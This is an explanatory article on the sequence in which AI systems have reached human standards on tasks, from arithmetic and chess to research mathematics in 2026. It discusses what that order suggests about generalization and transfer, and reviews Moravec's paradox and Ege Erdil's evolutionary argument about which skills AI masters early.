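# What the order in which AI masters tasks reveals about how models generalize

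## What it means for a task to fall to AI, and why the order is evidence

The order in which artificial intelligence (AI) masters tasks is the sequence in which computer systems have reached a human standard on different kinds of work. Electronic computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2016 a program could read photographs of the retina about as well as eye doctors. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Researchers and forecasters study this sequence for evidence of how AI systems learn, including whether getting better at one task makes a system better at others, and which ones.

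Two results from that November show how odd the order can look. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, an Anthropic model, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the people who maintain Lean certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, researchers at Google published a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One example printed in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

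It seems strange that AI can prove results in number theory yet miscount mugs, partly because counting is held to a much stricter standard. A proof has to be found only once, however many attempts fail first, but a count is useful only if it is right nearly every time. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show that number theory is easier for AI than counting mugs.

### Once, reliably, and in paid work

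People who say that a task has "fallen" to AI may mean that a system did it once to a stated human standard, that a system does it reliably, or that somebody now pays for a system to do it as part of ordinary work. These milestones can be years apart.

Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between answering a question correctly once and answering it reliably. They wrote their questions in groups of four close variants and scored each model on its chance of answering all four correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and met the sixteen-answer standard on 92.4% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-answer standard.

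Astra answered 92.4% of the questions correctly on all sixteen tries. If its errors fell at random, its 97.8% success rate would produce sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). Astra did better because it gets nearly all of the questions right nearly every time and a few wrong nearly every time, while weaker models' results vary more from one try to the next. Allowing Astra four tries at a question and counting any success raised its score by only a tenth of a point, to 97.9%.

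Reliability has also lagged for AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at 24 months of model releases and found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. On GAIA, one of their two tests, reliability barely moved.

Paid use can come later still, as in the well-documented case of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google, published an algorithm that detects the disease in photographs of the back of the eye. According to Retinal Physician's *Deep Learning to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the algorithm was at least as accurate as a group of ophthalmologists. Gulshan and colleagues warned that more research was needed to find out whether it would work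 in a clinic or improve anyone's care.

The next date comes from a different system, IDx-DR. Its trial enrolled 900 patients in primary care offices, where staff without specialist experience took the pictures after some standard training. The investigators required in advance that the system catch more than 85% of the people who had the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those who did not. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that it caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it in April 2018, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first approval of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

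Doctors had no standard billing code for AI screening until January 2021, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, and uptake stayed low after that. The manufacturer has reported installing IDx-DR in more than 1,000 clinics, but a study of US adoption still described it as "nascent" in November 2024, as OT's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reported. So the same task fell in 2016, in 2018, or in some uncertain later year, depending on which event is counted. The delay came almost entirely from trials, authorization and payment, rather than from limits on what the software could detect.

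### Training, generalization and transfer

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training means giving it an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a huge number of times. Gulshan and colleagues trained their model on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by several eye doctors.

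Large language models, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT, first learn to predict what comes next in a stretch of text, a stage called pretraining. Because the text already contains the right answers, no one has to grade the predictions, and developers can use a large part of the written internet. They then train the model further on narrower material, such as math problems whose answers a program can check.

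Developers want a model to generalize, which means performing well on cases that differ from the ones in training. A model that had only memorized its examples would be useless. The retinal algorithm had to generalize within one task, grading photographs from two collections that were not used in its training. Transfer is a stronger form of generalization, in which training on one task improves performance on another. If the retinal algorithm had also become better at reading chest X-rays, that would have been transfer.

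*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham's essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example of each extreme. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players and generalized to positions that weren't in its training, but it could do nothing else. Pretraining on fairly unselected web text, by contrast, made language models better than specialized programs at a range of language tasks that nobody had set out to teach them individually.

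### Two views of what carries over

Scores on very different tests tend to rise together from one model to the next, and Burnham's essay describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, or the shared-ability view, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, or the separate-abilities view, there are many abilities that each need separate work, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand for models that do everything.

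The shared-ability and separate-abilities views differ most over tasks that nobody trains for. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on the unevenness of AI abilities, Helen Toner mentions a chore that would be awkward to train on: planning a child's summer camps around dates, reviews and which friends are going where. The chore is not intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say what would count as a correct answer. On the shared-ability view, models should get better at it as they get better at mathematics and programming, even if nobody trains them on it. On the separate-abilities view, they should stay roughly where they are until a company decides that training them on it is worth the money.

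The two views also explain the order differently. If one general ability underlies all the tasks, each task becomes possible at a certain level of that ability, and models master the tasks one after another as the level rises. Every developer's models should then master them in much the same sequence, and a forecaster can hope to work out which task comes next. If the abilities are separate, the order reflects what developers chose to work on. It might easily have been different, and a forecaster would learn more from developers' budgets than from the tasks. In that case, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

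The order can therefore be informative where overall progress is not. On both views, nearly everything should improve while companies invest in nearly everything. The views differ on the exceptions, which are easy tasks that fall late and neglected tasks that improve anyway. It is hard to confirm that a task was neglected because, as Burnham points out, outsiders do not know what the models were trained on. Mixed positions are also possible, and probably more plausible than either extreme. The coffee mugs fit one in which reasoning is widely shared and seeing is partly separate. Toner gives forecasters a more practical reason to pay attention to the order. People tend to extrapolate a trend to its end point and skip over what happens on the way, and a period when AI can do one thing but not yet another may last long enough to matter.

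### Measuring how far two orders agree

People often claim that AI masters tasks from easiest to hardest for humans, or in the reverse order. A rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, can test such a claim.

Nearly everyone can count objects in a picture. Most people with some schooling can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. Grading retinal photographs takes an ophthalmologist, only a handful of people could hope to beat the world chess champion, and no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. These five tasks are listed by how few people can do them. In a ranking by when AI mastered them, counting comes last, because no system yet does it as dependably as people do across all sorts of pictures.

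| Task | Human difficulty rank | AI mastered it | AI rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in any picture | 1 | not yet (December 2026) | 5 | 16 |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | 2 | 1940s | 1 | 1 |
| Grading retinal photographs | 3 | 2016 | 3 | 0 |
| Beating the world chess champion | 4 | 1997 | 2 | 4 |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | 5 | 2026 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22. For n tasks without ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (that sum) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 132/120, or −0.1.

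A rho of 1 would mean that the tasks fell in exactly the order of human difficulty, easiest first, and a rho of −1 would mean the reverse. At 0, human difficulty would not predict, on average, whether a task fell early or late, and −0.1 is effectively 0. Rho uses only the ranks, so the fifty-odd years between multiplication and chess count no more than the ten between retinal photographs and the Riemann hypothesis.

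The same statistic works on scores. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 categories of easy questions by people's scores and by models' scores, and got a rho of −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. But they had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, and this kind of selection can distort a correlation.

### Other things that could produce an order

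Generalization is one of several possible explanations for an order. Another is how researchers choose the tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on picture questions that three people had each answered correctly, after removing the questions that models already handled well. On counting, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 27.5% of the questions, even with three tries at each. In *FlowBench* (2026), the same model scored 85.6% on questions about what lies near what in a scene, some of them counting questions, while people scored 71.3%. The people and the models there answered different subsets of the questions, so the gap is only indicative. Still, someone listing tasks in order could place "counting" before or after the human standard by choosing a different test.

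A task may also fall late because no one paid to have it fall sooner, and the date alone does not show whether this happened. Just after Google released its Gemini 3 model in late 2025, Burnham observed that Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and that its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A year later, one of Anthropic's models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have spent heavily on mathematics in between, or the skill may have come with general progress. The two views disagree about which explanation is right, and the timing is consistent with both.

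The correlation can also depend on which date is chosen for a task, though for some tasks the choice makes no difference. In the table above, retinal photographs could move from 2016 to 2018 or 2021 without changing rank, because no other task on the list fell in those years. But image-analysis machines could count well-separated blobs on a microscope slide decades before 1997, and a generous judge might accept that as the first time AI counted objects in a picture. Counting then moves from fifth place to second, the sum of the squared differences falls from 22 to 4, and rho rises from −0.1 to 0.8. Only eight of the 120 possible orderings of five tasks match the human ranking at least that closely. Two judges who disagreed only about what qualifies as counting would therefore reach different conclusions, one that human difficulty has nothing to do with the order and the other that it predicts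 the order rather well.

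## The order so far, from arithmetic to research mathematics

The date when AI mastered a task depends on what counts as mastery, so the table below gives the year and the standard each system met. Other people would choose different tasks, such as backgammon or translation, and would date some of these a few years earlier or later. Housework is missing because no robot yet does it as well as a person.

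| Year | Task | System | Kind | Standard it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Arithmetic | Electronic computers | Purpose-built | Far faster and more accurate than any person |
| 1961 | First-year calculus | SAINT, a program of hand-written rules | Purpose-built | Solved nearly all of a set of exam-style problems |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | Purpose-built | Took the world title after the champion withdrew ill |
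| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Purpose-built | Beat the world champion in one match |
| 2015 | Sorting photographs into categories | Neural networks | Purpose-built | Fewer errors than a trained person on one test |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Purpose-built | Beat one of the strongest players 4–1 |
| 2016 | Transcribing phone calls | Neural networks | Purpose-built | Matched professional transcribers on one test |
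| 2020 | Predicting protein structure | AlphaFold 2 | Purpose-built | Close to laboratory methods for many proteins |
| 2020 | Writing short, fluent text | GPT-3 | General | Readers could barely tell its news articles from human ones |
| 2023 | Professional exams | GPT-4 | General | Passed a simulated US bar exam |
| 2025 | Competition mathematics | Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google | General | Gold-medal score at one olympiad |
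| 2025 | Fixing bugs in software | Language models working as agents | General | In paid use, with no agreed human baseline |
| 2026 | Research mathematics | Language models working as agents | General | Solved problems that had defeated specialists, but not reliably |

### Purpose-built systems and general models

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ran on special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Neither it nor Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, could play the other's game. Their wins against the best human players did not bring AI closer to mastering any other task in the table, except that the publicity drew money and people to the next project.

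The order of the purpose-built entries therefore depends mostly on which problems attracted a good team, how fast computers were at the time, and how well the task suited the available methods. AI mastered Go nineteen years after chess because Go has too many moves per turn, and its positions are too hard to score, for the kind of search that Deep Blue did. That gap is not evidence about whether skill at chess helps with anything else.

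The entries from 2015 onwards have more in common. The systems for photographs, speech, Go and proteins were all neural networks, which learn from examples, and they arrived within about five years of one another, once researchers had worked out how to train large networks on graphics chips. But sharing a method did not mean that skill at one task carried over to another. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

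Unlike Deep Blue and Chinook, which each played a single game, a general language model can do many tasks. GPT-3 could write a news article, translate a sentence and answer trivia questions. GPT-4 passed the bar exam and did well on a range of other academic and professional tests. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for any of them, though some of the questions appeared in its training text. If one model improves at law, programming and mathematics from one version to the next, it makes sense to ask what carried over between them.

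The change came around 2019 or 2020, but the kind of system is a better dividing line than the date. AlphaFold 2 came out in the same year as GPT-3 and only predicts the shapes of proteins. Among the systems in the table, only the general models could plausibly show transfer between tasks. Even their gains are not all evidence of transfer, because companies train these models hard on particular skills, especially programming.

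### Mathematics since 2023

Mathematics has the best-documented sequence within a single field, and it includes both kinds of system. Computers were helping with proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved the Four Color Theorem by having a computer work through a huge but finite list of cases, and in 1996 a program settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, cites both as examples of more or less brute force. From about 2016 researchers added neural networks that guess which step or construction to try next. These systems still searched a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, and a program checked every candidate.

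Arithmetic comes first in the table, but language models could write passable essays before they could multiply. As late as 2023, people were mocking the best models for failing at multiplication, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves why the errors build up. Multiplying by an n-digit number on paper takes n smaller multiplications, one for each digit, and then an addition. Suppose a model adds perfectly but gets each small product wrong with some fixed probability. Two different sets of small products hardly ever add up to the same total, so a single wrong product nearly always spoils the answer. As the numbers get longer, the chance of a wrong answer approaches certainty. A model that got 99% of the small products right, with independent errors, would be correct about 90% of the time with a ten-digit multiplier and about 37% of the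 time with a hundred-digit one.

Results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, illustrate the shift from specialized to general-purpose systems. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A year later, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Former medalists graded its proofs, which were in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification.

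Unlike contest problems, research problems may have no known answer and may take more than a few hours to solve, and the first results on them were modest. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released a test called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas, small results that they had needed in their own unpublished work. According to Liu, expert reviewers accepted about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model and six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. In a second round, four AI systems were tested on ten new problems, and solutions to seven of them received at least one passing grade.

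On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found an arrangement with more pairs than he predicted. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, according to *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* in Quanta Magazine. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that."

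The pace then picked up. In July Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map is reversible whenever a certain quantity calculated from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. They found a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but sends different points to the same place. Liu points out that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate.

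In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which the paper calls normal at the frontier of mathematics. A typical result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

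One of the 372 was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some easy cases, they all lie in a vertical strip of width one, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any part of the strip except a sliver that gets narrower farther up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out the part of the strip below 1/8. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis.

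Informed observers did not expect this even a few months ahead. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as still as far out of reach for AI as for people. AI had solved one of them by the end of November, sixteen months after the olympiad gold.

Since 2023, language models have mastered mathematics in roughly the order a student would, from multiplication to contests to research. This progress fits both the shared-ability view and the separate-abilities view, because AI companies were paying for better mathematics at every stage.

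### Whether famous, old or obscure problems fell first

Research problems vary so much that "research mathematics" hardly counts as one task. AI solved obscure problems first. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems AI solved, and that these needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers.

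By the autumn, even famous open problems were being resolved. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. Counting mentions avoids having to ask anyone which problems matter, although it favors problems with a fixed name that authors can cite.

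The October release fits this pattern. Leech and colleagues find that 90 of the 372 problems come from an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The model therefore made progress on 18% of the list, compared with only about 9% of all the problems it was given. If OpenAI did not try all 500, the success rate on those it did try was higher. Some of the difference may come from extra effort, since OpenAI says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure. Another possible reason is that the model's training text contains decades of partial results and half-successful methods for a famous problem, but perhaps only a single paragraph about an obscure one.

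It is harder to tell whether a problem's age matters. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) reviewed mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI, and found 717 records of named open problems. They could date 329 of these, of which only 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were posed in 2026. Nobody knows how many old and new problems people tried, so these counts don't show that old problems are harder for AI.

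The dates also need care because Jin and colleagues had a language model label each record from the authors' descriptions, without checking the mathematics. The oldest problem on their list of full resolutions is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which dates from 1913. Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the AI presumably wrote out a known proof in a form that a computer can check. Still, some very old problems were resolved for the first time. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, reported the disproof in July of a 153-year-old conjecture by Maxwell, and the Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old.

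Many of the summer's best-known results were disproofs, but djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had produced over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, 78 of 372, or 21%. Jin and colleagues found a higher share, 181 disproofs among 510 problems labeled as resolved, or 35%. Their sample stops in August and includes many minor problems, so the share may have dropped as the models got better at long proofs, or it may be higher for problems that few people had worked on.

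The count of 32 in 100 includes everything that anyone solved, with any model, any budget and any amount of human help, so it is not a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a much stricter test. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August, choosing the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 to spend and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%), and the four other models solved none.

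Their test is hard partly for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. And because Bloom chose from the problems left in August, those easiest for AI had already gone. Both figures can be right. In the second half of 2026, AI was solving famous problems at an unprecedented rate, while one of the best publicly available models, working alone on a modest budget, still failed on nearly all of a hard set.

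### Why the Erdős problems went early

Erdős problems were prominent among AI's first research results largely because Thomas Bloom had collected them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, he started the collection in early 2023 for his own use. Erdős had scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers, and Bloom worked out how to state the unclear ones. By August 2025 the site had nearly 1,000 problems and a place for comments, and AI companies came to see it as a ready-made benchmark.

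The problems were also neglected. One mathematician told Scientific American that most are individual questions whose solutions won't necessarily have wider implications. Solving an obscure one is rarely worth a journal article, so professionals had little reason to spend a month on it, though a hobbyist with a chatbot had plenty. Quanta Magazine describes two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems in December 2025. They noticed that the model made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were. How people word a prompt can evidently affect when AI first completes a task.

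On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. The pair succeeded in early January with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. Liu notes that another problem AI solved that month had appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the olympiad.

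The companies' counts had the same problem. Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open and resolved 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of these as new solutions and eight as old ones that the model found in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four as new and nine as old. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were separate formal statements from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems. The early record partly measures how well models search old papers, and the number of new solutions was small until May.

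The subject matter probably also helped. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and graph theory, where language models have done better than elsewhere. Jin and colleagues found substantial use of AI in 11.7% of combinatorics papers but only 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations. They say they cannot tell whether the difference reflects what the models can do or which mathematicians are keen to use them. Any advantage from subject matter may have lasted less than a year, since the October release covered most broad areas of mathematics.

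Mathematicians mostly explain AI's solutions to all these problems by pointing to existing techniques used in unexpected places. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems for tracking AI's progress, says that as of July even the most impressive results had applied known techniques rather than developed new theory. Leech and colleagues judged the originality of the October zeta function proof similarly, writing that it introduces one new tool and that its main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible.

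Applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it is still generalization, and the same technique can work in very different areas of mathematics. In a few of his papers, Roman Sauer had used a favorite trick of replacing a geometric object with a related one from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behavior. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, he reported finding that trick, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335. He wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart."

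## Moravec's prediction and its evolutionary argument

Language models solved open problems in mathematics before any robot could reliably do housework. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same kind of gap in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox. His explanation for it matters more to a forecaster than the observation itself, because it has implications for the tasks that AI has not mastered yet.

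### Why seeing might be harder than chess

Robot researchers encountered the gap between reasoning and physical skills in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that pure reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely.

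Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to leave descendants, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is still bad at it. People misjudge which is harder because everyone can see and walk, but only a few can play chess well. *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) also explains why clerical work is so tiring. A clerk adding up figures has to ignore the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and any family worries, so most of the effort goes into suppressing the rest of the mind, which a calculator doesn't have to do.

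In 1991, Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

### The estimate from the retina

Moravec thought that a shortage of computing power caused most of the deficit, and he tried to estimate how much a machine would need. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts from the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Those programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement at one point in an image. The retina does this at about a million points, ten times a second, so a computer would need 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second to match it. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec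 estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per cubic centimeter as the retina. It also assumes that a program can reproduce what a few hundred neurons do together without imitating each one, and Moravec accepted that imitating them in finer detail might need far more power. As a check, he pointed out that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody can measure that fraction and a tenth would have sounded just as plausible.

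Moravec's estimate also rose over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounted that he had started with one trillion operations a second in 1974, when he thought an Apollo-scale project could build such a machine in about ten years. *Mind Children* raised the figure to 10 trillion by scaling up from the retina according to the number of neurons, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion. Computing prices had been falling faster than before, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

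Moravec also attributes the early failures to inadequate hardware, which he argues held back perception research for thirty years. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the ones AI researchers could afford stayed at roughly a million instructions a second, which he considered barely enough to match an insect.

Moravec was describing a delay, though popular versions of the paradox treat it as a lasting rule that whatever comes easily to people is hard for machines, and some people take comfort from it about robots. *Mind Children* predicted that machines would match people at both perception and reasoning in about forty years. The 1998 paper compared AI to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. The water had long since covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorization, and was just reaching the foothills of chess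 and theorem proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected to be covered within another half century, or by about 2048.

Moravec's sequence has held up surprisingly well for such an old forecast, but it has two problems. He placed theorem proving beside chess, yet AI did not solve hard research problems until nearly thirty years after Deep Blue's win. He also placed social interaction among the last abilities AI would master, yet chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject while robots still struggle to handle objects. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but AI acquired it earlier than his sequence predicted.

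### Erdil's version of the argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reworked the evolutionary argument. He thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's age alone cannot explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

*Mind Children* describes a billion years of experience as encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Erdil first argues that this cannot be literally true, because the genome is too small to store the strengths of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400), less than 1/100,000 of the space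 needed. Moravec himself noticed the mismatch in 1998. Erdil concludes that evolution designed the brain's layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest, so evolution did not train the brain the way a company trains a neural network.

Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he treats each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. The brain therefore performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100 AI chip. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person has used 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30.

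Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms, where better algorithms use computing power and data more efficiently. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 had at least as much computing power as the brain and much more data. If people still beat them at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

The brain does not have better algorithms than AI for every task, since even a mid-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be large for skills that are old and where being better at them strongly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little benefit when everyone else is bad at it, so he thinks selection for it was weak until human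 culture took off. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for the brain to have a large advantage. He therefore expects AI to master a task earlier if selection for it was weak and AI can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime.

The claim about data is the weakest step. It is true of text, but no archive of hand movements is comparable to the written internet, and a toddler has spent thousands of hours grabbing and dropping things. Robots may lag because they have had less data than a child, even if the child's brain has no better algorithm. This matters for forecasting because a company can pay people to record more data but can't schedule the discovery of a better algorithm.

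Language is also hard for the argument to explain. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Children also learn from what they see and do, so counting words exaggerates the gap. Still, the brain seems to learn language very efficiently, even though language evolved fairly recently. The brain may learn more efficiently than AI in general, with AI catching up first where data is plentiful. If so, a skill's evolutionary age would predict less than Erdil supposes.

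### A proxy for early automation

Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests estimating it from how much people vary. Long, strong selection tends to reduce that variation. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore treats a wide gap between the median person and the best, after the same amount of training, as a sign that selection on the skill was weak and that AI will master it early. People instead take a wide gap as a sign that a task is difficult, so they think chess is harder than walking.

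One reader objected in the comments that hardly anyone could match Olympic gymnasts or professional basketball players, however much they trained. Another replied that evolution had favored walking and running, while most Olympic gymnastics and professional basketball involves movements people haven't long practiced. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary person would still lose to a top chess player if given 4.5 times as much thinking time. The reply is a good one, but it requires someone to decide which movements are ancient before measuring the gap between experts and ordinary people, a judgment the proxy was supposed to replace.

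### How Erdil's forecasts have done

Erdil named four kinds of work that he expected AI to take over early, at least partly, and three that he expected to take longer to automate.

| Work | Erdil's forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, though not reliably |
| Software engineering | Early | Companies pay for agents that write and repair code |
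| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Pictures and music in paid use; no agreed standard for novels |
| Remote parts of senior management | Early, mainly as help for managers | No human baseline to judge by |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | People still do the skilled handwork |

The prediction about mathematics was the best of these, because so few people expected the results of 2026. Erdil thought the only obstacle was a shortage of good data, which companies could overcome by paying experts and generating synthetic examples.

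The forecast about software was safer. Margondai and colleagues cite an index, published only months after Erdil wrote, in which scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, rose 67.3 percentage points in one year. Memorization explains some of that gain, since models found the faulty file far more often in the test's own repositories than in others, but customers have kept paying for coding agents. The forecast about art was safer still, because people were already paying for AI pictures and songs in 2024.

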